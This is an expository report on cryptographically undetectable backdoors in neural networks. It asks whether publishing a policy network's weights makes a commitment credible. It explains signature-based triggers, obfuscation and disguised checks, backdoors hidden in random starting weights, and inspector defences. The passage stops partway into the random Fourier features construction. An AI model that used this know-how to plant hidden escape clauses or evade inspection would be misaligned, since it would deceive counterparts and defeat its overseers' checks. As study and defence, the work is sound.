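# Undetectable backdoors in neural networks and the credibility of a disclosed policy

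## Background: committing by publishing a policy

A backdoor in a neural network is a planted feature that lets anyone who holds a secret change the network's output on inputs of their choice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some simple networks can carry backdoors that no feasible inspection will find, even when the inspector has the complete network. The paper is concerned with customers who hand the training of a network to a firm they do not trust. Its result also bears on the theory of commitment, because an agent can try to commit to a policy by publishing the network that will act for it and inviting others to check what the network will do.

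In this report, the committer is the party that discloses a policy and claims to be bound by it. The counterpart has to decide whether to rely on that claim, and an inspector is anyone who examines the policy on the counterpart's behalf. The disclosed policy is a neural network, published in full, that maps situations to actions. A backdoor planted by the committer is an escape clause, a way to make the policy depart from the commitment it appears to embody.

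### Why a party would bind itself, and why the bond must show

Having fewer options can be an advantage. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) illustrated this in *An Essay on Bargaining* with a house sale. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it, so the seller has no reason to believe the buyer when he says he won't pay more than $16,000. The buyer can change this by making an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather not buy it. The seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

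The bet works only if the seller knows about it. Otherwise it limits the buyer without changing the seller's behaviour. The bet must also stay in force, and Schelling pointed out that the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to cancel it. Schelling also described a device closer to the subject of this report, a bargaining agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change. The other side can see both the instructions and how hard they are to change.

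The house buyer binds himself to get a better price, whereas a promise binds a party for the other side's benefit. Schelling thought promises were needed wherever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. His example is the corporation's legal "right" to be sued. Lawsuits are unwelcome, but a firm that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. Where no such device is available, both sides may lose. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner may be willing to swear silence, but they may find no way to make the oath binding. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who counted the same problem, an inability to commit to peaceful alternatives, among the reasons rational states go to war.

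*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that the party making it will follow through. They may believe a commitment that the party won't keep, or doubt one that it will. Disclosure is supposed to prevent these errors by letting the counterpart inspect the mechanism that binds the party. Schelling warned, in discussing threats, that any loophole weakens a commitment if the counterpart can see it. The same reasoning applies to promises. A loophole that the counterpart can't see doesn't reduce the commitment's credibility unless the counterpart suspects that it exists.

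### Programs that read each other

A game-theoretic model of commitment by disclosure starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose, once and simultaneously, to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

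In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that chooses an action, instead of choosing the action directly. Each program can read the other's text before choosing. This relies on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can open and compare. Tennenholtz's three-line program cooperates if the two submitted programs are identical and defects otherwise.

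Suppose both players submit it. The texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. Now suppose one player submits anything else, however clever. The texts no longer match, so the program that stayed the same defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Nobody gains by switching. Formally, a pair of programs $(p_1, p_2)$ is a program equilibrium if, for each player $i$ and every alternative program $p_i'$,

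$$U_i(p_i', p_{-i}) \le U_i(p_i, p_{-i}),$$

where $U_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff once the programs have run and $p_{-i}$ is the other player's program. Mutual cooperation, impossible in equilibrium when the players choose actions directly, becomes an equilibrium in a single round, with no court, no reputation and no second meeting.

Tennenholtz showed that this extends well beyond one game. For each player there is a threat point, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible:

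$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i}).$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player's threat point is 1. A program equilibrium can produce any combination of strategies, including randomised ones, that gives every player at least their threat point. The programs play their parts in that combination if all their texts match. If one player's text differs, the other programs limit that player's payoff to the threat point.

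Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, called the equilibrium that relies on identical texts fragile. Two programs that behave identically but differ by a blank space will defect against each other. Later work replaces the comparison of texts with reasoning about behaviour. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a program named DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It searches for a formal proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and it cooperates only if the search succeeds. Andrew Critch and co-authors had shown that when DupocBot meets its own copy, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though it looks circular for each to prove that the other finds a proof. Since the proof system proves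 only true statements, an opponent that will defect cannot exploit DupocBot.

### From programs to weights

Few people would write an agent's whole behaviour as three lines of code today. They would train a network. A policy network is a function $\pi_\theta$ that takes a description of the situation and returns an action, or a probability for each available action. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that fix how strongly each artificial neuron influences those in the next layer. There may be millions or billions of them, and nobody sets them by hand. Training starts from random weights, typically draws from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and then improves them in many small steps. In the form that Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, give for policies, each step is

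$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha \nabla_\theta J,$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The random start is no mere formality. Without it, training tends to get stuck in poor configurations, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. It also means that every trained network contains a large quantity of numbers that came, supposedly, from a fair draw.

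Like the programs in Tennenholtz's work, model weights are both instructions and data. Others can copy them, compare them and run them on any situation they like. Duclaux and colleagues list model weights as a possible commitment device, alongside software code, company bylaws and constitutions. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) extends the idea to continuous parameters. In its simplest model, each player chooses one number $\theta_i$ and cooperates with probability $\sigma(\theta_i + \gamma\theta_{-i})$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and the constant $\gamma$ measures how strongly a player's behaviour responds to the other's parameter. A player who raises their own number cooperates more, which lowers their payoff, but also makes the other player cooperate more, which raises it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the paper's formula gives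 a tipping point of $\gamma = 3/7$. Above it, a player who starts near the midpoint and gradually adjusts their number to increase only their own payoff moves towards cooperation. This result describes the direction of learning near that point, and whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium must be checked separately. The model also assumes that each player can see all of the other's parameters and that everyone knows what the parameters mean.

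The last part is a strong assumption for real networks. Lin and colleagues call weights opaque to other agents, and very different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* draws a comparison with the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers have its complete wiring diagram, but after years of effort they still cannot explain most of what the worm does.

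Opacity undermines Tennenholtz's construction. An exact comparison works as well on weights as on code, but it establishes only that two files are identical. A reader can see what three lines of code do, but not what a billion weights do. A counterpart who adopted the committer's file as its own could therefore pass the comparison while running a network with a backdoor that only the committer can use.

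Better tools may eventually make the weights of honestly trained networks readable. But a dishonest committer can try to make reading the weights as hard as solving a problem that cryptographers believe nobody can solve. Understanding how requires a little cryptography.

### Keys, signatures and the loan classifier

Cryptographers call a computation efficient, or feasible, if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For an input of size 1,000, a procedure that needs $n^3$ steps takes a billion, which a laptop can do in seconds. One that needs $2^n$ steps takes about $10^{301}$, which no machine will ever finish. Unless stated otherwise, an inspector is limited to efficient computation. This is a mild restriction on any real inspector, and the proofs depend heavily on it.

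A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, for example, but nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. One-way functions are only conjectured to exist, but the conjecture is about as safe as any in this field, since practically all of modern cryptography depends on it.

Cryptographers can build a digital signature scheme from any one-way function. The owner generates a secret signing key and a public verification key together. The owner uses the signing key to compute a signature, a string of digits, for any message. Anyone with the verification key can check whether a signature belongs to a given message, and the checking procedure is entirely public. Without the signing key, no efficient procedure can produce a valid signature for a new message, even for a forger who has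 read the checking procedure and collected genuine signatures on many messages of their choice.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate a backdoor with a hypothetical bank that hires a machine-learning company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The network takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and outputs "approve" or "deny". The bank tests the network on applications held out from the training data and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has built the network so that any application can be changed slightly, for instance in the least significant bits of the requested amount, to get it approved. Snoogle can then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells each one which bits to change.

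The alteration is called the trigger, and the secret Snoogle needs to work it out is the backdoor key. The bank's test fails because it samples ordinary applications, which almost never contain a trigger by accident. Whether a more thorough test could succeed depends on the precise definition of "undetectable".

A counterpart is in one respect worse off than the bank, which can tolerate a classifier that is nearly always right. A policy that is nearly always followed may not protect the counterpart, because the committer may need its escape clause only once, when it would gain the most from using it.

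### The running example and one assumption

Publishing a network's weights doesn't show how a policy will act if its owner later runs a different network. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists modification after inspection among the standing difficulties of commitment by source code, and *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) gives an example. Two cars meet at an intersection, inspect each other's programs and settle on a rule that obeys a shared signal. An owner who can then alter his car to misread the signal does strictly better than one who cannot. From here on, we assume that the published weights run unchanged whenever the policy acts. This assumption favors disclosure because it rules out the easiest way to cheat, but it doesn't rule out an escape clause that is in the published file from the start.

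The example throughout is a small game in which the committer has disclosed a policy and the counterpart chooses whether to enter a deal with the committer or stay out.

| What happens | Counterpart gets | Committer gets |
|---|---|---|
| The counterpart stays out | 0 | 0 |
| The counterpart enters and the policy honours the deal | 5 | 5 |
| The counterpart enters and a hidden clause fires | −10 | 12 |

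Both parties gain if the deal is honored, but the committer gains 7 more by breaking it. This is the kind of incentive to cheat that made Schelling's promises necessary.

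## What undetectable means

The committer in this game profits from a hidden clause only if the counterpart enters the deal, so the clause must stay hidden when the counterpart inspects the network. Goldwasser and colleagues made this requirement precise by comparing an honest way of producing a network with a dishonest one. A backdoor is undetectable if no feasible inspection can reveal which of the two produced the network.

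### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Honest training uses an algorithm called Train, which draws labelled examples from a data source and returns a classifier $h$, a network that outputs +1 or −1 for each input $x$. In the running example, +1 means that the policy honours the deal and −1 that it breaks it. Train also takes a whole number $n$, the security parameter, which sets the scale of everything else. A larger $n$ means longer secrets and larger inputs to hide them in.

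The dishonest way consists of two algorithms. Backdoor stands in for Train and returns a network $\tilde h$ together with a backdoor key $\mathsf{bk}$. Activate uses the key to turn an input $x$ into a trigger $x'$ that satisfies

$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The number $\gamma$ caps the size of the change, so the altered description still looks like the same deal, but the network gives the opposite answer. In a variant of the definition for networks that output any number from −1 to 1, the key holder also chooses the output, and the network has to come within a tolerance $\beta$ of it. This variant suits an escape clause better because a committer usually wants a particular action, not just any different one.

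Now suppose an inspector $A$ examines a network and either raises an alarm (output 1) or doesn't. The inspector's distinguishing advantage is the difference between its alarm rates on the two kinds of network:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_A(n) = \bigl|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\bigr|.$$

An inspector that flags every network catches every backdoor, but its advantage is zero. An inspector that flags 30% of honest networks and 32% of backdoored ones has an advantage of 0.02. If a fair coin decided whether the network was honest or backdoored, this inspector would guess right 51% of the time.

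The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector's advantage is negligible, which means that as $n$ grows, the advantage eventually falls below one over any fixed power of $n$. An advantage of $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but one of $1/n^3$ is not. An undetectable backdoor passes any accuracy test like the bank's, because a measurable loss of accuracy would give the inspector an advantage.

### What the inspector sees

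A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the advantage is negligible for every efficient inspector who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if this still holds when the inspector has every weight and connection. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) also gives the white-box inspector the training data. A committer who publishes its weights gives the inspector white-box access, so black-box undetectability is enough to protect its clause only if the counterpart just runs the published file on test cases and never examines its contents.

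Both notions limit the inspector to efficient computation. Statistical undetectability drops that limit and asks how much the two distributions of networks differ in themselves. The usual measure is the total variation distance. If $p$ and $q$ are the probability densities with which Train and Backdoor produce a set of weights $\theta$, the distance is

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |p(\theta) - q(\theta)|\,d\theta,$$

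and it equals the largest advantage that any test could have, however long it runs. (Goldwasser and colleagues also define a "statistic-access" version, in which the inspector sees only averages such as the error rate. Despite the similar name, this is a much weaker guarantee.)

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, require only that this distance shrink towards zero as the networks grow, and in their construction it is not negligible. The first layer of their networks compresses $d$ input numbers into $m$ using random Gaussian weights that training never changes, and planting the backdoor makes those weights very slightly too small in magnitude on average. An inspector can add up their squares and gain an advantage of order $\sqrt{m/d}$. They also prove that no test beats this by more than a logarithmic factor.

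With $d = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, the sum of squares for an honest first layer averages 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. Planting a backdoor lowers the average by about 100, so this test would be right roughly 51% of the time. Cryptographers would not normally accept such a leak, because someone who sees many samples can combine the evidence. A counterpart with one published policy has only one sample. But if the same committer had published 800 separately backdoored networks, the combined total would average about two standard deviations below the honest value.

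This backdoor also differs from the one defined above in that it lets the key holder change an input substantially while barely changing the output, so a policy would keep acting as if the input were the same.

### Indistinguishable from what

All these definitions compare Backdoor with a particular Train, so a claim of undetectability means little until that Train is specified. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) use an honest procedure that trains a network in any way one likes and then obfuscates it, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A firm might do this to protect its trade secrets. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, a backdoored network is white-box undetectable among networks produced this way. It would stand out immediately among ordinary trained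 networks, but so would an honest obfuscated one. A counterpart who refuses obfuscated policies is safe from this construction, but also turns away honest committers who obfuscate.

If Train uses no randomness and the inspector has the training data, the inspector can run Train again and compare the result with the committer's file. Any difference would reveal tampering, so a backdoor can escape white-box inspection only if the honest procedure uses some randomness. One of the constructions in the 2022 paper, which uses a hard problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), tampers only with the random numbers.

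The comparison also uses honest networks as its baseline, whatever flaws they have. If every network from Train already had inputs that reverse its answer, a backdoored network could have them too without looking unusual. A counterpart therefore needs assurance both that the committer followed Train and that Train produces policies worth relying on.

### Large $n$ and hard problems

Black-box and white-box undetectability are asymptotic, so they describe what happens as $n$ grows without limit and guarantee nothing about a network of a particular size. They are also conditional on a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The proofs are reductions, which show how to turn any efficient inspector that detects the backdoor into an efficient solver for that problem. If the problem turns out to be easy, or is easy at the size the committer chose, the proofs no longer rule out detection.

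*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between a theorem and a working backdoor. It describes an implementation of the lattice-based backdoor in standard numerical software, with inputs of up to 128 coordinates and secrets that touched at most 40 of them. Six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the networks' behaviour, found no significant difference from clean networks. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that nothing shows the underlying problem is hard at these sizes, just as factoring is hard in general but easy for small numbers. To rule out that the tests were too weak, they also compared pairs of clean networks and again found no significant difference. But this comparison can only show how often the tests raise false alarms, not whether they would detect a real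 difference. A determined inspector could also try tests designed for this construction.

### Planted triggers and natural ones

Many networks give wrong answers when certain inputs are changed slightly, even if nobody has planted a backdoor. Researchers call the changed inputs adversarial examples. Geometry explains part of this. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues consider inputs of $d$ random bits and a classifier that is wrong on 1% of them. Almost every input is then within about $\sqrt d$ bit flips of one that the classifier gets wrong. For 10,000 bits, that is on the order of 100 flips. The argument assumes that the bits are independent, which is rarely true of real data.

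Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, compare backdoors with adversarial examples. Someone looking for an adversarial example takes the network as given and searches for a similar input, while someone planting a backdoor searches for a similar network.

Goldwasser and colleagues list four differences between the two:

- Even if Train is guaranteed to produce networks without adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer can produce one that looks the same to every efficient inspector and in which every input has a trigger nearby. No efficient test can then certify that a given network is free of them.
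- Anyone may find and use a natural adversarial example, whereas a planted trigger requires the backdoor key.
- Proof that the trainer ran the prescribed algorithm doesn't exclude a backdoor, because the trainer can manipulate the random numbers that the algorithm used.
- Planted triggers need a much smaller change, about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon > 0$, compared with about $\sqrt d$ for natural ones.

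The claim about the key is weaker than it sounds. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 paper never analyses how well someone without the key could find adversarial examples. They report that, for the lattice-based backdoor, such a person can efficiently find stronger ones than the key provides. The backdoor would then give the committer no special power over the policy, since an outsider could do at least as well.

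The claim about size is asymptotic too. For their simplest construction, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a secret of about 2,048 bits, and a trigger may have to change about that many coordinates. In an input with a million coordinates, $\sqrt d$ is 1,000, so the planted trigger would be the larger change. With a hundred million coordinates, $\sqrt d$ is 10,000, so the planted trigger would be much smaller.

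### Learning from a trigger in use

Undetectability applies to the network before anyone has used the backdoor. Once the committer has used it, observers may have seen a trigger. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing a trigger doesn't help observers make new ones.

The formal definition compares two observers. The first has the network and can ask the key holder for triggers for any inputs it chooses. The second has only the network. Each must produce a pair of nearby inputs on which the network gives different answers, and the first may not reuse a trigger it has already received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient observer of the first kind, some efficient observer of the second kind succeeds with nearly the same probability. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues state a simpler version, in which nobody without the key can find any such pair. A network with natural adversarial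 examples may fail that version because of those examples rather than the backdoor, so the 2022 paper makes the requirement comparative.

Non-replicability and undetectability are separate properties. The lattice-based backdoor is white-box undetectable, but its triggers are $x' = x + \mathsf{bk}$, so an observer who sees one input before and after the change can obtain the key by subtraction. Collins and colleagues add that the same offset, recurring across many unrelated inputs, might show up in a log even though inspecting the network doesn't reveal the backdoor.

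### Five tasks for an inspector

People use "detecting a backdoor" for several tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. An inspector might try to tell whether a backdoor exists, find one trigger, reconstruct the rule that determines which inputs are triggers, recognise a trigger when it arrives, or remove the backdoor's effect. Formal undetectability concerns only the first task, telling whether a backdoor exists.

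Kalavasis and colleagues give an example in which every task is easy for someone who can read the network. The network checks whether the least significant bits of the input contain a password and, if they do, returns the answer specified by the neighbouring bits. An inspector who finds this check has the rule and the password, and can delete both. An inspector limited to queries would have to guess the password. A password of 100 random bits has about $10^{30}$ possible values, so guessing won't produce a trigger or reveal that one exists. This inspector can still remove the effect if they know where a password would have to be, by overwriting those bits with random ones before the input reaches the network.

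If a digital signature replaces the password, the network contains only the public verification key. An inspector may be able to tell from the weights that a check is there, and Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that the inspector could examine it directly. The inspector can copy the check and run it on every incoming input to recognise triggers, but can't produce a trigger without forging a signature.

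No efficient inspector can tell that the lattice-based backdoor exists, but an inspector can find inputs that change the network's answer. Those inputs don't show that someone planted a backdoor if networks without one have them too. The same is true of the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, even if the inspector has unlimited computing time. An exhaustive search would find pairs of inputs that the network barely distinguishes, but honestly generated random first layers also have such pairs, with high probability.

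A trigger can be easy to recognise when it arrives even if nobody could have found it beforehand. Suppose the counterpart knows that an honest policy accepts every deal below some price and rejects every deal above it, and the committer has planted an exception at one secret input out of $2^{100}$. Queries will locate the price quickly but almost certainly miss the exception. If the policy later rejects a deal below that price, the counterpart can easily see that it has broken the rule. Christiano and colleagues study this kind of defence, in which the defender judges a particular input, because judging the network alone can be impossible.

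Removal can also succeed without any of the other tasks. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it, using only queries, if the correct answers have a suitable structure. For example, suppose the correct answers are given by a linear function, so that $f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$ for every $r$. The defender can draw $r$ uniformly from a suitable set, query the network on $x + r$ and on $r$, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each query on its own is a random input, so a trigger hidden in $x$ never reaches the network intact. The result is reliable as long as the network is right on nearly all random inputs, and the defender never learns whether the committer planted anything.

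## Triggers that work like digital signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures as triggers in their first construction. The construction works for any classifier, and no feasible amount of testing will reveal the backdoor.

### How a valid signature takes over

A simpler version of the construction uses no cryptography. The committer divides the input's entries into $n$ groups and picks a secret string of $n$ bits, one for each group. The network checks whether the number of non-negative entries in each group is odd or even, and gives its normal answer unless all $n$ results match the string. If the string is random, any particular input matches with probability $2^{-n}$. Someone who knows the string can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one entry per group, and can use one further entry to choose the network's answer. But anyone can find the string by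 reading the network, or work it out from enough triggers.

The full construction replaces the fixed string with a signature that depends on the rest of the input. It treats an input as three parts: $w$, which holds most of the description of the situation, a single bit $y$, and a slot $\sigma$ of $n$ bits. If $h$ is the honest network and $\mathsf{vk}$ the verification key, the backdoored network is

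$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w,y) \text{ under } \mathsf{vk},\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The backdoor key is the signing key. To make its policy break the deal described by $w$, the committer sets $y$ to 1, which selects the output −1, signs the pair $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into the slot. This changes at most $n+1$ bits of the input. They have to be bits that nobody cares about, such as the last digits of some large quantities, because a signature looks like a random string.

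### Why testing cannot find it

By the formula, $h$ and $\tilde h$ can give different answers only on an input that carries a valid signature. An inspector who finds such an input without the signing key has forged a signature.

To turn this into a proof, take any efficient inspector $A$ who can only query the network. A would-be forger, who has just the verification key, trains an honest network, attaches the signature check to it and lets $A$ run its tests. The forger looks at every query $A$ makes. If one of them contains a valid signature, the forger has succeeded. If none does, every answer $A$ received is the answer the honest network would have given, so $A$ is no more likely to raise an alarm. Therefore

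$$\mathrm{Adv}_A(n)\le \Pr[\text{one of } A\text{'s queries contains a valid signature}],$$

and the right-hand side is negligible if the signature scheme is secure.

The argument doesn't rely on keeping the verification key secret. The forger could give $A$ the complete network, with the check visible, and an input on which the two networks differ would still be a forgery. The construction therefore guarantees more than black-box undetectability, because even an efficient inspector who has all the weights can't use them to find an input on which the clean and backdoored networks disagree. If the policy honours a million test deals, that record is almost exactly as likely with the clause as without it, so the counterpart learns essentially nothing about whether the clause is there.

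The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist. It applies to any model $h$ because it uses only $h$'s answers and does not depend on how $h$ works or was trained. The backdoored model is still a neural network, since a neural network can compute anything that a circuit of logic gates can. With lattice-based signature schemes, the signature check needs only four layers, so adding it does not deepen a network that already has four or more. The input must have more than $n+1$ bits, and the theorem covers a network that gives one answer to one input.

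### What a reader of the weights learns

The construction is not white-box undetectable. In the plain version, someone who reads the weights can find the signature check, its verification key, the parts of the input it examines, and what the policy does when a signature is valid. In the running example, the inspector could tell the counterpart that the policy will break any deal if the right bits accompany the deal's description.

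However, the inspector could not demonstrate this on a single deal, because that would require forging a signature. The inspector also can't tell from the weights who holds the signing key, or whether a committer that claims to have deleted it has done so.

### Why one trigger does not give away the next

An observer who sees the lattice-based backdoor used once can use it on any input. The signature-based backdoor is non-replicable because each signature covers $w$, the rest of the situation, so a signature that breaks one deal is invalid for a deal with a different description. The observer could replay the input if exactly the same situation came up again, but the definition of non-replicability doesn't count reusing a trigger as replication.

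The proof needs a slightly stronger kind of signature than the basic one. The stronger kind also prevents anyone without the signing key from producing a second valid signature on a message that already has one. With the basic kind, an observer might turn one trigger into another for the same deal.

Non-replicability also requires that seeing triggers doesn't help an observer find natural adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues show that someone who has seen no triggers can find a pair of nearby inputs with different answers just as well. This person generates a new pair of keys, puts the new verification key into a copy of the network, and runs the observer's procedure on the copy, signing a trigger whenever the procedure needs one. If the procedure produces a suitable pair of inputs, that pair almost certainly doesn't depend on a new signature, since producing one would be forgery.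 The pair therefore also works on the original network.

All this depends on what the committer signs. In the variant that Vaikuntanathan and colleagues sketch, the last few coordinates of the input hold both the message and its signature, and the signature doesn't cover anything else. An observer could copy those coordinates from one trigger onto any other input. The variant satisfies their simpler definition, in which the attacker has never seen a trigger, but it would fail the 2022 one. (Anyone with the verification key can also confirm that a used signature was valid, which matters if the counterpart wants to prove that the committer cheated.)

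### A test on image classifiers

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built a version for image classification in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). They hid a message and its signature in the least significant bits of an image's pixels, and paired an ordinary network with a signature checker that can override the network's answer.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the clean network classified 92.26% of the test images correctly. The backdoored network scored 92.29% on images with the signature in the wrong pixels and 0.80% on images with it in the right ones. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the backdoor was reliably producing wrong answers rather than random ones. On ImageNet, which has larger images, accuracy was 80.11% without a correctly placed signature and 1.03% with one. These results show that the mechanism works, but they are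 not evidence that it is undetectable, a claim that rests on the proof.

The size of the input limits which signatures a trigger can use. A signature from the widely used scheme Ed25519 is 512 bits long, which fits into the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. A signature from Dilithium2, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, is 19,360 bits (2,420 bytes) long, and Ngo and colleagues could use it only on ImageNet. A policy that takes only a dozen rounded numbers as input would have no room for either signature.

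The backdoor was also slow. In the worst case, Dilithium2 with the smallest network, reading the hidden message and signature out of the image took 25.8 times as long as classifying it. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, which take longer to run anyway. The published algorithm does this extraction for every image, even those without a signature, so a counterpart could notice the delay while testing ordinary inputs. A backdoor with this delay can still meet the definition of black-box undetectability, which covers only the network's answers, not how long they take.

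This implementation has the copying problem too. The signed message contains a text chosen by the attacker and the image's correct label, but not the picture itself. As the algorithm stands, an observer could copy the least significant bits of one triggered image into another image of the same size and set off the backdoor. Ngo and colleagues base their claim of non-replicability on the signature scheme, which prevents observers from forging signatures but not from reusing valid ones.

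### Refusing policies that contain a check

A counterpart who has the weights can defend against the plain construction by refusing any policy that contains a signature check. Van Harskamp (2025), in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, added such a check to TinyBERT, a small language model, and reports that anyone with full access can easily detect it because it is a clearly separate function. Refusal also does little harm to most honest committers, who can remove the check and publish again.

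Some committers may have a good reason to build a signature checker into a network. Ngo and colleagues use the same kind of checker to prove who owns a network, trace leaked copies, and restrict access to authorised users. In their access-control test, the CIFAR-10 network was right 92.26% of the time for users with a valid key and 9.91% of the time for everyone else. But a committer's good intentions don't remove the counterpart's risk, because whoever holds the key can still change what the policy does. The committer can move access control to a separate program outside the policy. An ownership mark of this kind is harder to accommodate, because it works by making the network give planned wrong answers to signed inputs.

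It is harder to recognise a check that its author has hidden. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), which studies malicious components built into a network's structure, suggests looking for unusual parts by eye, or using automated analysis to find parts whose outputs always stay within the same fixed bounds. It warns that visual inspection is much harder when software has designed the network, because such designs are already irregular. Automated scanning can cover many models. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a scanner called Guardian examined 4.47 million model versions and flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These figures count warnings and don't show how many backdoors the scanner missed.

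A planted component can also be very small. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that adds a fixed vector to the network's internal state when the input contains a particular piece of text. They designed it to blend in with ordinary model operations and note that earlier studies found such backdoors hard to detect even in simpler architectures. A signature check is larger and should be easier to spot.

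To disguise a signature check, the committer has to make it look like part of a trained network. Goldwasser and colleagues think the four-layer lattice version would look fairly natural, but they could not prove that it is undetectable to someone with the weights. In a thesis, van Harskamp tested a disguise that rewrites both the signature check and the hash function (which condenses a message to a short string before signing) as neural networks. TinyBERT took 0.49 seconds to process a batch of text on its own, 0.46 with the plain check, and 3.24 with the disguised one. The slowdown would be less noticeable in a larger model, but van Harskamp still claims only black-box undetectability for this version.

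The disguise also weakened the cryptography. The published design for the neural hash function sometimes gave different messages the same hash. Van Harskamp excluded the input values that caused this and relied on tests to show that the rest were safe. If two messages have the same hash, a signature on one is valid for the other, so a trigger seen on one deal could work on another. A committer who replaces a well-studied component with an improvised one may lose the guarantees that made signatures attractive.

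Kalavasis and colleagues prove that obfuscation can hide the check completely, but only when all the networks being compared are obfuscated. The 2022 paper's co-author Or Zamir told Quanta Magazine that obfuscated code might still look suspicious, though it would give a malicious trainer plausible deniability. That deniability won't help a trainer whose counterpart refuses obfuscated policies.

A counterpart therefore does better to specify in advance what policy it will accept than to search for every possible disguise. It could require a particular architecture, with no additional components, and a particular training procedure. With no place for a separate checker, a committer would have to build one into the weights of the ordinary layers while keeping them indistinguishable from trained weights. Further training would not reliably remove an existing check, since most natural versions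 of such a check are unaffected by gradient descent. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether anyone can plant a white-box undetectable, non-replicable backdoor in a natural training procedure.

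## Backdoors hidden in random starting weights

A committer can plant a backdoor without adding any component to a network, by choosing its random starting weights. The lattice-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, which is white-box undetectable, works this way in networks whose first layer stays random throughout training. A counterpart could therefore fix the architecture, data and training procedure in advance, check that the committer followed them, and still not know whether the policy has a backdoor.

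### Turning every wave upside down

The honest procedure uses random Fourier features, a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The trainer draws $m$ vectors $g_1,\dots,g_m$, each with $d$ independent Gaussian entries, and $m$ offsets $b_1,\dots,b_m$ between 0 and 1. These numbers never change again. Each vector and its offset define a feature, which is a wave running across the space of inputs. Training sets only the weights $w_i$ that combine the features:

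$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

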